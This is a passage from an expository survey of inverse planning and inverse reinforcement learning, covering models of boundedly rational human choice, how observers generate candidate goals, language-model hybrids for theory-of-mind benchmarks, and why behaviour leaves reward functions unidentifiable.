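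The park's probability stays at one third because someone going there is equally likely to step east or north, however reliable he is. The café's probability can't rise above two thirds, since even a perfect planner heading for the park would take this step half the time. Between β = 1 and β = 3, the café's probability rises only slightly, but the library goes from unlikely to almost impossible.

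Suppose the walker wants the café but absent-mindedly steps north. The café and library columns then swap, and an observer who assumes β = 3 gives the true goal a probability of 0.002. An observer who assumes β = 0.5 gives it 0.18 and will recover sooner. Assuming a high β therefore leads an observer to draw stronger conclusions from every step, including mistaken ones.

### Duplicated options

Suppose two equally good routes lead to town, one along the river and one along the canal. The softmax rule, applied to whole routes, gives each a probability of 1/2. The council then paints a line that divides the canal path into two identical lanes. There are now three equally good routes, each with probability 1/3, so the probability of taking the canal rises to 2/3, although nothing about the journey has changed.

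The softmax rule inherits this fault from the choice axiom of the psychologist Duncan Luce, which makes an option's probability equal to its desirability divided by the total desirability of all the options. Economists have known about the problem since Gerard Debreu raised it in 1960. If choices reflect hidden reasons, the fault comes from assuming that the reasons for each option are independent. The model makes a separate random draw for each lane, even though anything that attracts a person to the canal that morning applies to both lanes.

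The fork raises the same issue. Probabilities of 1/3 each make sense if the two right-hand roads differ as much as a route over a hill and a route through a valley. If they only pass on either side of a flower bed, hard Q-values come closer to a sensible answer by giving the left road 1/2, but only because the flower bed happens to come after the fork. Neither version considers how similar the routes are.

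Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, proposed a repair that does. They divide each route's weight by the amount of similar company it has:

P(route) ∝ exp(β × reward of the route) / (sum of its similarities to all routes, itself included).

If identical routes have similarity 1 and completely different ones 0, the river route's weight is divided by 1 and each canal lane's by 2, so the river and the canal return to a probability of 1/2 each. Between these extremes, similarity falls smoothly as the distance between two routes' features grows. If the two canal lanes were only half alike, each lane's weight would be divided by 1.5 and the river's probability would be 0.43.

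To test the repair, Bobu and colleagues asked people recruited online to choose a path around an obstacle on a grid. One group chose between a left and a right path of equal length, and 47.5 per cent went left. The other group had the same left path and three similar paths on the right. Based on the first group's choices, the softmax rule predicts that 23 per cent of the second group will go left, and the repaired rule predicts 47.5 per cent. The actual figure was 41 per cent. Even with only 37 people in the second group, this result is clearly incompatible with the softmax rule, and it is compatible with the repaired one. However, the researchers had set the repaired rule to treat the three right-hand paths as practically identical, and people tended to favour one of them.

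Similarity between routes also affects what an observer learns from a demonstration. The softmax rule spreads probability over all of a route's near-copies, so a route with many of them looks like weak evidence for any reward function, but an observer using the rule draws conclusions that are too strong from a route with few. In simulations, reward inference with each rule was more accurate when the simulated people followed that rule.

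Bobu and colleagues then had 12 people guide a robot arm carrying a coffee mug. An arm can move in too many ways to list, so the observer has to compare each demonstration with a random sample of other movements. When given one demonstration at a time, the repaired rule produced more consistent inferences across samples in two of the three tasks. When the researchers pooled all 12 demonstrations, the ordinary rule was more consistent. Nobody knew the participants' true rewards, so the experiment could not show which rule was more accurate.

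### Mistakes with a pattern

However an observer modifies it, the softmax rule describes mistakes that are independent of one another and less likely the worse they are. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* argues that this kind of noise can't account for all the ways people fail to make the best choice. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, give the example of a man who smokes every day but wishes to quit. An observer who allows only for random mistakes will conclude after a few weeks that he wants to smoke. The observer will predict his behaviour very well, but the smoker would say that the observer has misunderstood what he wants.

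Evans and colleagues modelled two failings, false beliefs and time inconsistency. For time inconsistency they used hyperbolic discounting, which divides a reward that is d steps away by 1 + kd, where k is the strength of the discounting. If each step is a day and k is 1, a person prefers 100 dollars today to 110 tomorrow, which is worth only 55. But the same person prefers 110 dollars in 31 days, worth 3.44, to 100 in 30 days, worth 3.23. When the thirtieth day comes, they change their mind and take the 100. The usual discount factor γ never causes such a reversal, because it shrinks a reward by the same proportion for every day of delay.

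People with this discounting can plan in two ways. A naive planner expects his future self to weigh options as he does now, while a sophisticated planner knows that she will be tempted. Suppose that doughnuts are worth 10 and lunch at a vegetarian café is worth 20. A doughnut shop has one branch 4 steps away and another 5 steps away in the opposite direction, and the café is 2 steps beyond the second branch. With k = 1, the nearer doughnuts are now worth 10/5 = 2 and the café 20/8 = 2.5, so the naive planner sets off for the café. When he reaches the door of the second branch, the doughnuts are worth 10 and the café 20/3 ≈ 6.7, so he goes in for doughnuts instead.

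The sophisticated planner foresees this. A back street leads to the café in 8 steps without passing the shop, so lunch there is worth 20/9 ≈ 2.2. That is still more than the nearer doughnuts are worth, so she takes the long way round.

We can infer a good deal about the café's value from either walk. If doughnuts are worth 10 and neither planner makes random errors, the naive planner's walk is possible only if the café is worth between 16 and 30 to him. Below 16 he would have gone to the nearer branch, and above 30 he would have walked past the second one. The sophisticated planner's detour implies that the café is worth between 18 and 30 to her. An observer who allows only for random error would conclude that he likes doughnuts and took one wasted step, and could explain her detour only as carelessness.

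Evans and colleagues compared the two kinds of observer on three episodes, in which a character eats doughnuts twice and reaches the café once, by the long way round. A model without time inconsistency inferred that the character preferred doughnuts and treated the detour as noise. Their own model, which inferred preferences, beliefs, the type of planner, k and β together, gave a probability of 0.59 that the character preferred the café. Of 50 people who saw the same episodes, 54 per cent (±7 points) also thought the character preferred the café. That range includes an even split, so the result doesn't show that people favoured the café, but it shows that many of them didn't judge the preference only by how often the character ate at each place.

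In another experiment, 120 people who had already seen the character go to the café twice rated temptation as the best explanation of the naive walk, and avoiding temptation as the best explanation of the detour. A different group, who had no such history and wrote their own explanations, more often mentioned false beliefs or ordinary preferences. For example, the character on the naive walk might not have known about the nearer branch, and the one who took the detour might have been heading for a noodle shop on the back street without knowing that it had closed. The model ranked the explanations in much the same way, because temptation explains these walks only when the café's value falls in a narrow range.

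A person can also be wrong about how the world works. *What Is It You Really Want of Me?* (Gong and Zhang, 2020) studies people who give a robot feedback while holding mistaken beliefs about what its actions will do. For example, someone who wrongly thinks a delivery robot slips on tiles may object when it crosses a tiled kitchen. If the robot assumes she knows it doesn't slip, it will wrongly conclude that she wants it to stay out of the kitchen.

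### Plans that fail

A person may also not have thought far enough ahead. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) uses a maze in which each key opens one door and is then used up. An agent wants a blue gem behind two doors. It spends its first key on the first door before fetching the others it needs, and can no longer reach the gem. No optimal plan for the blue gem includes that move, so under a planner built on optimal Q-values, the move is evidence against the blue gem being the goal. To a human onlooker, it looks like a failed attempt to get the blue gem.

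Zhi-Xuan and colleagues put the imperfection into the planning. Their agent works like this:

1. It draws a search budget at random, which is the number of situations it will consider before acting. Middling budgets are the most common.
2. It searches for a route, usually exploring the situations with the lowest f = cost so far + rough estimate of the distance left, but sometimes less promising ones.
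3. When the budget runs out, it carries out the partial plan it has.
4. It plans again when that plan ends or when something unexpected happens.

One poor plan can therefore produce a run of poor steps. If each step independently has a 0.12 probability of being wrong, as for the walker, the probability of five wrong steps in a row is about 1 in 40,000. If a person instead adopts a bad plan one time in 20 and follows it, the probability of the same five steps is 1 in 20.

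The observer uses Sequential Inverse Plan Search (SIPS), which keeps a collection of weighted guesses called particles, each pairing a goal with a partial plan. When the observer sees a new step, it extends only the plans that have run out, then multiplies each particle's weight by the probability of that step under its plan. If a few particles end up with nearly all the weight, the observer replaces the others with copies of them. It can also revise some particles, either by trying a goal close to the agent's current position or by replanning from the point where the plan stopped matching the observations. The probability of a goal is the share of the total weight on its particles. Because the agent in the model plans as it goes, the observer never has to solve the whole problem for every goal in advance.

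Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared SIPS with Bayesian IRL using the softmax rule. On one path, the agent picked up a key, set off and then went back for a second key, which it needed only for the blue gem. When the agent turned back, people's judgements and SIPS's inferences both shifted to the blue gem. Bayesian IRL still favoured a yellow gem, because the softmax rule treats undoing one's own steps as a fairly common error. The study had only eight participants, whose judgements over ten paths, six of them inefficient or failed, correlated at 0.89 with SIPS and 0.51 with Bayesian IRL.

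The accuracy tests used larger samples, but they don't separate the benefit of SIPS's model of planning from the benefit of needing less computation. With three quarters of a path visible, SIPS ranked the right gem first 74 per cent of the time. Bayesian IRL scored 33 per cent, which is chance with three gems, because it could not finish solving a maze with about 100,000 states. A version of Bayesian IRL that was told in advance which states the agent would visit scored 80 per cent. Much of SIPS's lead in accuracy therefore came from needing less computation, and the comparison with human judgements is better evidence for SIPS as a psychological model. SIPS was also fairly accurate on paths from five human volunteers, naming the right goal 79 per cent of the time in the maze and 73 per cent in a puzzle about spelling words with blocks.

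### How far ahead people look

The search budget in SIPS is a nuisance that the observer averages over. Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, made it something to infer. They start with a planning algorithm that improves its answer the longer it runs, and treat the stopping time as a hidden property of the person. If π_b is the policy the algorithm reaches after b rounds, then

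P(a | s, goal) = Σ P(b) × π_b(a | s, goal), summing over budgets b.

The softmax rule adds the same kind of noise to every decision, while a short planning budget produces predictable errors. A chess player who looks two moves ahead will fall into traps that take three but will rarely miss a checkmate in one. Jacob and colleagues tested the model on inferring destinations from routes, inferring speakers' meaning from their words, and predicting people's next chess moves. It matched or beat softmax models in all three. The inferred budgets also tracked measures of player skill and task difficulty, which suggests that they capture something about thinking and are not just an extra parameter.

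One planning budget per person may still be too simple, since the same driver looks further ahead on an empty road than in traffic. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which time pressure made people plan less deeply and the prospect of a large loss stopped them from exploring a line of action any further. A lower discount factor γ can't reproduce this, because it only reduces the weight of distant rewards. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away still has about a third of its full weight.

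Their method trains several planners on one shared reward function. A planner of depth h adds up the rewards of the next h steps and relies on a learned estimate for everything later. A separate network, the router, then gives each depth a probability p(h|s) in each state, and the predicted policy is the mixture

π(a|s) = Σ p(h|s) × π_h(a|s), summing over depths h.

Kim and colleagues used two video-game-like tasks, crossing a busy street (52 people) and overtaking on a highway (47 people). On held-out episodes, the method predicted 64.7 per cent of people's actions in the first task and 71.8 per cent in the second, compared with 54.9 and 62.9 per cent for a standard method that plans without a limit. Some of this gain may come from the router, an additional stage that the researchers fitted directly to people's actions, rather than from modelling foresight. The inferred depths did correlate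 with participants' reports of anxiety in one task and of impulsive movement in the other, which the researchers did not give the model.

### People who are still learning

All these models assume that people know what they like. Ramachandran and Amir explicitly assumed that the person is not experimenting. But someone new to a film service may watch a western, two comedies and a documentary before discovering that she prefers thrillers, so her early choices reflect curiosity more than taste.

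Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, worked out what an observer can infer from such a person's choices. The person sees the reward of each choice after making it, while the observer sees only the choices. What the observer can infer depends on how the person learns.

In one case, the observer assumes only that the person choosing has "no regret", meaning that her average regret per choice shrinks towards zero as she makes more choices. Regret is the total reward she would have had by making the best choice every time, minus the total she actually got. The observer can then learn which option is best for her by always guessing that it is the one she chose last. If her regret over T choices is at most f(T), the observer's guesses lose at most 1 + f(T) in total. But Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that no method is guaranteed to learn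 how much she likes each option. If she settles on thrillers and never watches anything else, the observer can't tell whether she likes comedies nearly as much or far less.

In the other case, she chooses by the softmax rule, using estimates of her rewards that get closer to the truth over time. Occasional comedies are now informative, because their frequency depends on how much lower their reward is. The observer can count her choices and use the proportions to estimate the difference in reward. Suppose that she picks thrillers and comedies equally often for her first 20 films and then watches thrillers 80 per cent of the time. With β = 1, the true difference in reward is ln 4 ≈ 1.39. After 100 films, thrillers make up 74 per cent of the total, which gives an estimate of 1.05. After 1,000 films, the estimate is 1.35. Her early choices affect the estimate less as she watches more films, provided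 that she learns fast enough.

So a person who keeps making mistakes reveals more about her preferences than one who stops, as long as the observer knows how her mistakes depend on what she wants. These results are theorems about idealised learners. Abdel Sadek and colleagues conjecture but do not prove that an observer can also guarantee good predictions of the softmax learner's choice probabilities.

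### Learning the planner from data

People can plan badly in many ways, and an observer seldom knows which one explains the behaviour. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, describe a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline because he misjudged the time. An observer who attributed this to hyperbolic discounting might conclude that he enjoys writing through the night. Shah and colleagues therefore asked whether a program could learn the planner from behaviour instead of assuming one.

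Behaviour alone can't determine both a person's reward function and how they plan, because any reward function can fit the behaviour if paired with a suitable planner. One study therefore assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks, and tested two methods. The first learns the planner from 7,000 tasks with known rewards, then uses it to infer the rewards in 1,000 others. The second has no known rewards, so it starts with a planner trained to imitate a perfect one, then adjusts the planner and the rewards together. In both, the planner is a neural network designed to approximate the Bellman calculation.

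The demonstrators were 12 simulated agents moving around small grids. Some planned perfectly, and others were short-sighted, naive or sophisticated about temptation, or over- or underconfident about where their steps would take them. Half of them also made softmax errors. Shah and colleagues scored each method by planning with the inferred rewards and measuring what fraction of the maximum true reward the plan would earn.

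| Planner | Average score |
|---|---|
| Network trained to imitate a perfect planner | 67% |
| Network trained to imitate a softmax planner | 80% |
| Learned, with some rewards known | 90% |
| Learned, with no rewards known | 86% |

Learning the planner therefore worked better than assuming the wrong one, but the neural network was a poor planner. When Shah and colleagues replaced it with an exact calculation, the score for the perfect demonstrator rose from about 87 to 98 per cent. They concluded that the network's inaccuracy lowered scores more than learning the biases raised them. Their detailed results support this only for demonstrators without random errors, for whom the exact calculation scored at least 87 per cent, even when they were biased. For demonstrators with random errors, it sometimes scored below 10 per cent. Its average over all 12 demonstrators was 72 per cent, lower than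 that of either learned planner.

The second method also depended on its starting point. When Shah and colleagues left out the initial training on perfect behaviour, the program got better at predicting what the demonstrators would do on grids with the same rewards but different walls. For the perfect demonstrator, its accuracy rose from 64 to 72 per cent. However, acting on the rewards it inferred earned less than 3 per cent of the possible reward.

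## Where the candidate goals come from

A better model of how people plan makes each goal's score more accurate, but it can't add a goal that the observer never considered. Bayes' rule divides all of the probability among the goals on the list, so if the true goal is missing, the observer can become almost certain of a wrong one.

### A goal that is not on the list

Suppose the walker at the corner is going to a pharmacy, eight cells east and one north, while the observer still considers only the café, the library and the park. He walks three steps east, one north and five more east, which is one of the shortest routes. With equal priors and β = 1, the observer reaches these conclusions along the way.

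| Steps so far | Café | Library | Park |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 east | 0.96 | 0.001 | 0.04 |
| 3 east, 1 north | 0.83 | 0.003 | 0.17 |
| 3 east, 1 north, 1 east | 0.97 | 0.001 | 0.03 |
| 3 east, 1 north, 2 east | 0.98 | under 0.001 | 0.02 |
| 3 east, 1 north, 5 east | 0.98 | under 0.001 | 0.02 |

After the fifth step he is right beside the café. His next step takes him away from it but raises the probability that he wants to go there. The step is a mistake for every goal on the list, but the softmax rule gives it a probability of 0.10 if he wants the café and 0.06 if he wants either of the others. His last three steps have a probability of 0.06 under every goal, so they don't change the observer's estimate. When he reaches the pharmacy, the observer is 98 per cent sure that he wants the café.

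Bayes' rule compares the listed goals only with one another, so the result is the same whether they all explain the walk well or all explain it badly. To detect when the true goal is missing from the list, the observer can add a fourth possibility, "somewhere else", under which every available move is equally likely. If its prior probability is 0.05, its probability rises to 0.07 after six steps, 0.23 after seven, 0.56 after eight and 0.84 when he arrives. This increase comes late, doesn't show where he is going, and would also occur if he wanted the café but had lost his way.

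### Lists, features, predicates and grammars

The simplest source of candidates is a list that a researcher writes by hand, like the three marked goals in the maze experiments. This works when the researcher has designed the whole world and knows that it contains no other possible goals. Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* that most computational models of human goal inference have assumed a small, fixed set of goals, which leaves open how people think of plausible goals in the first place.

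IRL usually replaces the list of candidate goals with a set of features and a weight for each. Each pair of weights on flatness and travel time defines a different reward function, so two features give infinitely many candidates without anyone having to write them out. But a person may want something that no feature measures. Suppose the traveller takes the flat road because it passes a bakery. An observer who records only flatness and time will conclude that he dislikes hills, and will wrongly expect him to choose flat roads in a town where he knows no bakeries. Watching more trips will make the estimated weight on flatness more precise but won't correct the mistake.

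Planning languages let an observer build goals out of smaller parts. They describe a state with predicates, which are statements such as in(apple, fridge) that are either true or false. An action has preconditions, which must be true before anyone can take it, and effects, which are the statements it makes true or false. A goal is a combination of statements that a person wants to make true. Twenty statements give more than a million combinations, but hardly anyone would want most of them, such as having the apple in the fridge and the lamp on.

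A grammar over goals is a set of rules for building goals, each rule with a probability, and it can give the odder combinations a low prior. Baker's lists of stops, described earlier, follow a grammar with two rules: a goal is either a single place or a place followed by another goal. These rules generate infinitely many goals, with lower priors for longer ones. However, a grammar can only build goals from its vocabulary, so this one can produce any sequence of places but not the goal of avoiding a person.

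### Recognising goals with a planner

Researchers in plan recognition, an older branch of artificial intelligence, often compared behaviour with a library of known ways to reach each goal. Ramírez and Geffner (2009), in *Plan Recognition as Planning*, used a general planning program instead. Their method looks for the most efficient plan for each goal, then the most efficient plan that also includes the observed actions. If the two are equally efficient, the goal remains a candidate.

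This test rules out a goal as soon as a person does anything wasteful on the way to it. In *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners* (2010), Ramírez and Geffner replaced it with a probability. For each goal G, the planner finds the cheapest plan that fits the observations O and the cheapest plan that doesn't. The likelihood depends on the difference in cost:

P(O | G) = 1 / (1 + exp(β × [cost of fitting O − cost of not fitting O])).

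This applies the softmax rule to a choice between two plans, as in the earlier calculation for the maze with a gap in the wall.

Suppose someone sees a woman take a mug from a cupboard, and each action costs 1. Making tea takes five actions with the mug, or seven if she fetches a cup from another room. Making toast takes four actions, or six if she takes the mug out and puts it back. She can't empty the cupboard without taking the mug, so the cost of doing so is infinite. With β = 1, the likelihoods are 0.88 for tea, 0.12 for toast and 1 for emptying the cupboard. If the priors are equal, the posteriors are 0.44, 0.06 and 0.50.

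The method needs only two runs of an ordinary planner for each goal, whereas the walker's observer needed Q-values for every action the walker could have taken. It also handles gaps in the record, because a plan must include the observed actions but can also include unobserved ones. This version assumes that each action has only one possible result and that both the woman and the observer know exactly how the kitchen looked at the start.

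Ramírez and Geffner (2016), in *Heuristics for Planning, Plan Recognition and Parsing*, showed how to translate an older library into a planning problem, so the same programs can work with both. But a planner doesn't supply the candidate goals. *Domain Independent Goal Recognition* notes that Ramírez and Geffner assume someone provides a small set of possible goals, and that their method never reconsiders a goal once it has eliminated it.

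### Thinking of goals while watching

People seem to think of new goals as they watch. When a friend boils a kettle, tea comes to mind, and if the friend then takes out a packet of pasta, so does dinner. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues modelled this by extending SIPS, the algorithm from the previous section that keeps a small collection of weighted guesses. They tested it on Block Words, a game in which someone stacks lettered blocks and an observer guesses the word. After every action, the model does the following:

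1. It proposes new words that would complete what the person has just built, using statistics about which letters tend to follow one another.
2. For each new word, it simulates someone who plans to spell it and computes how probable all the actions so far would be, multiplied by the word's prior.
3. It divides this by the probability of proposing the word, so that a word doesn't gain extra weight just because it comes to mind easily.
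4. It updates the weights of the older guesses and resamples, so that the collection stays small.

Suppose the person puts an i on top of n and k, which makes "pink" an obvious guess. Then the person puts a t on top of the p. "Pink" still fits the letters in the first stack, but someone spelling it would now have to take the t off, so the model gives it much less weight. The model generates new candidate words after every action, so it can still find the true goal if that word was missing at the start. It scores each later guess against all the actions so far.

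Zhi-Xuan and colleagues asked 100 people to play 8 of 16 rounds each. Players could type any English word of three to eight letters that the blocks could spell, which left 145 to 807 possible words. The researchers measured how far each model's probabilities overlapped with people's guesses, from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (a perfect match). The new model scored 0.35 when it kept only two guesses at a time. Exact inverse planning over every possible word scored 0.31, and proposing words without planning scored at most 0.32. Even the guesses of two random halves of the participants overlapped by only 0.44.

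The differences between the models are small, but clearer in some rounds than in others. When the person's actions would have been irrational if the obvious word were the goal, people were considerably more accurate than the model that only completed words, which suggests that they were thinking about plans. When the first few moves misleadingly suggested a word, people held on to it for longer than exact inference would, which suggests that they weren't considering every possible word. An observer who keeps only two guesses in mind will often leave out the true goal, and people seem to make the same mistake.

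For settings without a dictionary, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest getting similar statistics about goals from language models, whose training text describes people pursuing almost every kind of goal.

### Hybrids with language models

Besides suggesting goals, a language model can translate a description into a form that a planner can use, or replace the planner by estimating how probable an action would be for someone with a given goal. Researchers have divided the work between language models and inverse planning in several ways.

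NIPE, the system from the game show with the coloured keys, keeps an ordinary planner. The candidate goals are the three trophies given in the question. GPT-3.5 translates each sentence into code, and the program builds a map that fits the description. A search algorithm finds the best route to each trophy, and the softmax rule scores Alice's actions. The prior favours trophies that are easier to reach.

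Ying and colleagues compared NIPE's answers with the judgements of 46 people on 18 scenarios. The correlation was 0.93, compared with 0.66 for GPT-4 and 0.10 for GPT-3.5 when prompted directly. GPT-3.5 therefore inferred goals poorly on its own, though it translated well enough for a planner to infer them. In one scenario, the silver trophy is three steps south of Alice, the bronze is five steps south, and she walks four steps south. People and NIPE chose the bronze, because she had walked past the silver. Both language models chose the silver. These results date from 2023 and are weak evidence about current models.

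NIPE can only handle worlds that are simple enough to write out as code. Jin, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *MMToM-QA*, used a language model as the planner in a system called BIP-ALM. They also built a benchmark for theory of mind, which is the ability to work out what other people believe and want. It has 134 videos of a simulated person looking for things at home, with 36 actions per video on average, and written descriptions to go with them. There are 600 questions with two possible answers each, half about beliefs and half about goals. In one, Mary opens a cabinet containing a bag of chips and closes it again. Is she looking for the chips or for a condiment bottle? BIP-ALM answers in four steps:

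1. A vision program and GPT-4 turn the video and text into predicates and a list of actions.
2. GPT-4 turns each possible answer into a hypothesis about the person's goal and belief.
3. A smaller language model, trained on simulated household behaviour, estimates how probable each action is for someone with that goal and belief.
4. The program multiplies these probabilities and picks the more probable hypothesis.

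BIP-ALM answered 76.7 per cent of the questions correctly in 2024, compared with 93.0 per cent for people and 44.0 per cent for GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images. On questions like the one about Mary, GPT-4V scored only 4 per cent. Guessing would have scored 50 per cent, so GPT-4V was making the same mistake almost every time. Jin and colleagues think its answers relied on the assumption that the goal was something in the cabinet. But closing the cabinet without taking anything is good evidence that the goal isn't there.

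The next benchmark, *MuMA-ToM* (Shi, Ye and colleagues, 2024), added a second person, who might help or hinder the first. Its 900 questions, each with three possible answers, are about beliefs, social goals such as helping and hindering, and what one person thinks the other wants. The researchers' system, LIMP, uses GPT-4o to turn each answer into a hypothesis covering all three topics. GPT-4o then estimates how probable each action and remark would be under each hypothesis, and LIMP multiplies the estimates. LIMP scored 76.6 per cent, compared with 50.6 per cent for GPT-4o alone and 93.5 per cent for people.

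Shi and colleagues attribute the gap to language models being better at the forward problem than the inverse one. If Jessica wants to stop Kevin from finding his magazine, GPT-4o can easily write a lie for her to tell him, but it is much worse at working out from the conversation that she is lying. LIMP therefore uses GPT-4o only for the forward problem and does the inversion with Bayes' rule. Errors in reading the videos don't explain much of the gap, because GPT-4o still scored only 53.2 per cent when the researchers gave it the correct list of actions.

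BIP-ALM and LIMP don't have to think of any goals, because the questions provide them. *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models*, a 2025 survey, names this as a limitation of both. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *AutoToM*, let the language model decide what to include. It chooses which hidden variables matter, such as a goal or a belief, proposes a few values for each, and estimates the probabilities that connect them. The program then scores the resulting model as

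−(entropy of the answer) − α × (number of hidden variables),

where α sets the cost of each extra variable. If the score is too low, AutoToM adds a variable or includes an earlier action.

In one example from the AutoToM paper, a florist called Kavya sees fresh roses, a monkey damages them without her knowledge, and she starts arranging them. AutoToM has to infer whether she believes they are fresh. Its first model leaves out her action and gives each answer a probability of 0.5. The entropy is ln 2 ≈ 0.693 and the penalty is 0.04, so the score is −0.733, just below the threshold of −0.693. AutoToM then adds her action and her goal of making a beautiful bouquet, so that what she does with the roses can count as evidence of what she believes.

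With GPT-4o as its language model, AutoToM averaged 80.9 per cent on five benchmarks, compared with 63.4 for GPT-4o alone. But its scoring rule favours more certain answers, even when they are wrong. When the observer was 98 per cent sure that the walker wanted the café, the entropy was only 0.09, so a rule like this would not prompt a search for other goals, such as the pharmacy. Zhang and colleagues also report that the language model sometimes proposes irrelevant hypotheses and misjudges the likelihoods of similar ones.

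Thought-tracing, a system covered in *Modeling the Mental World for Embodied AI* (2026), is closer to the method for Block Words. It keeps a set of weighted guesses about a person's mind, written in ordinary sentences, and updates them as the person acts.

### Does a language model need inverse planning?

Language models have improved greatly since the first hybrids, so they might now infer goals just as well without a planner. *Who Knows What—and What Does It Support?* (Liao, Shen and colleagues, 2026) provides the most recent comparison. Its system, PIP-ToM, starts with an inverse planner that uses a language model for its likelihoods, and adds a record of what each character has seen, heard and done. PIP-ToM raises the likelihood when something in the relevant character's record supports a hypothesis, and lowers it when something contradicts the hypothesis. These adjustments are rules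 of thumb, so the results aren't strictly posterior probabilities.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers. Hi-ToM is a set of written stories with questions about nested beliefs, such as what Anne thinks Bob thinks.

| Method | Language model | MMToM-QA, beliefs | MMToM-QA, goals | MuMA-ToM | Hi-ToM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | GPT-4o | 55.7 | 32.3 | 63.6 | 50.0 |
| Direct question | GPT-5.4 | 98.0 | 49.7 | 85.4 | 87.0 |
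| AutoToM | GPT-4o | 96.7 | 69.3 | 81.4 | 72.5 |
| PIP-ToM | GPT-4o | 99.7 | 90.3 | 92.6 | 95.0 |
| PIP-ToM | GPT-5.4 | 99.7 | 91.3 | 94.6 | 95.5 |
| People | – | 97.5 | 88.5 | 93.5 | – |

These results are good evidence that language models alone are catching up with inverse planning methods. Without any inverse planning, GPT-5.4 did better on MuMA-ToM and Hi-ToM than AutoToM did with GPT-4o, and it correctly answered almost every question about beliefs in MMToM-QA. On MuMA-ToM, PIP-ToM beat asking the model directly by 29 points with GPT-4o but by only 9 with GPT-5.4.

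Goals are the exception. GPT-5.4 did no better than a coin toss on the MMToM-QA questions about goals, while PIP-ToM, using the same language model, got 91.3 per cent right. Inverse planning was designed for this kind of inference. Later models have overtaken GPT-5.4, though, and might do better.

It is less clear that the hybrids benefit from the planning itself. PDDL-Mind, another 2026 system in Liao and colleagues' comparison, translates a story into states and actions in a planning language, checks that each action was possible, and records who saw or heard what. Liao and colleagues classify it as state tracking, not inverse planning. With GPT-4o, it scored 85.7 per cent on the questions about goals, using only the text. Much of the hybrids' benefit could therefore come from keeping an accurate record of events. But a record isn't always enough, since on 300 questions about what one character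 thinks another wants, the full PIP-ToM system scored 96.7 per cent, compared with 76.0 per cent for matching the possible answers directly against the evidence.

A language model could also learn from an inverse planner during training. MindZero (Liao and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model using a planner's estimates of how likely each action is. The trained model then answers in one pass, without running the planner. If this works well, inverse planning could remain useful for training language models even when they no longer need it to answer questions.

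MMToM-QA and MuMA-ToM always include the right answer among the options, so they can't measure how often a system would miss a goal that isn't listed. A robot working with a person may not have such a list. *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (Mangalindan, Gokhale and colleagues, 2026) tests a robot that builds a block structure with a human partner. Each sees a picture of the finished structure from their own side only, so the robot has to infer its partner's picture. For each candidate picture, GPT-5.4 nano, a small language model, predicts what the partner would do, then compares this with what the partner did.

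In a test with five people, participants needed 5.2 steps on average when the robot estimated their goal and 6.4 when it used the same language model without estimating the goal. The study is too small to establish that goal inference caused the improvement. The researchers gave the robot a list of four pictures as candidate goals, including a decoy that no participant received. The test therefore included an extra goal on the robot's list, but never a missing one.

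## What behaviour cannot reveal about a reward function

A reward function is identifiable from a given kind of data if unlimited data of that kind would single it out. Records of behaviour usually do not identify a person's reward function, even if the observer has the right list of goals and knows exactly how the person plans, including β and γ. Uncertainty about how the person plans adds further ambiguity.

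How much harm an ambiguity in the reward function does depends on what the observer uses the function for. Some ambiguities hardly ever matter, but others lead to false predictions as soon as the person's surroundings change.

### Constants and scale

Adding a constant c to every reward does not change behaviour in a task that never ends, because every Q-value rises by c/(1 − γ) and the differences between actions stay the same. It can change behaviour if the person can end the task. The walker, for example, loses 1 with every step until he arrives. If we added 2 to the reward for each step, he would gain 1 per step and would do best never to arrive.

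A perfect planner's behaviour also never reveals the scale of its rewards, and a softmax planner's does so only if the observer knows β.

Neither ambiguity matters much for predicting or helping one person, but both matter more for comparing people. For example, someone with one umbrella and two friends can't tell from the friends' past choices which friend minds the rain more without knowing how reliably each friend chooses what they prefer.

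### Potential shaping

Potential shaping adds rewards that cancel out along any path. Take any function h that gives a number, called a potential, to each state, and replace the reward function r with

r_h(s, a) = r(s, a) + γE[h(s′)] − h(s),

where E[h(s′)] is the average potential of the states that action a can lead to. A person who moves to s′ gains γh(s′) now and loses h(s′) one step later, on leaving. Discounted by one step, the loss is also γh(s′), so the two cancel. Over a whole path, only −h(s₀) remains, where s₀ is the starting state, provided that h is zero wherever an episode ends. Every action in a state therefore loses the same amount:

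Q_h(s, a) = Q(s, a) − h(s).

Subtracting h(s) from the value of every action in state s doesn't change which action is best. It doesn't change the choice probabilities under the softmax rule either, because the factor exp(−βh(s)) appears in every action's weight and cancels when we divide by the sum of the weights.

Suppose a woman leaving a park comes to a fork, where the left path leads to gate L and the right path to gate R. Let γ = 1 and β = 1. Taking the left path has a reward of 1, and every other action has a reward of 0. Let gate L have a potential of −5 and everywhere else 0. The shaped reward for taking the left path is 1 − 5 = −4, and the shaped reward for leaving by gate L is 0 + 5 = 5.

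| | True reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Left path | 1 | −4 |
| Leaving by gate L | 0 | 5 |
| Right path | 0 | 0 |
| Leaving by gate R | 0 | 0 |
| Total for going left | 1 | 1 |
| Total for going right | 0 | 0 |

She goes left 73 per cent of the time under either reward function. Under the true one she enjoys the path, and under the shaped one she dislikes the path but loves the gate. An observer cannot tell which is right from her choices at this fork, however many they see.

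Then the council reroutes the left path to lead to gate R as well. Going left is still better under the true reward function (1 against 0), and she still goes left 73 per cent of the time. But it is now worse under the shaped reward function (−4 against 0), so an observer who had inferred that function would expect her to go left only 2 per cent of the time.

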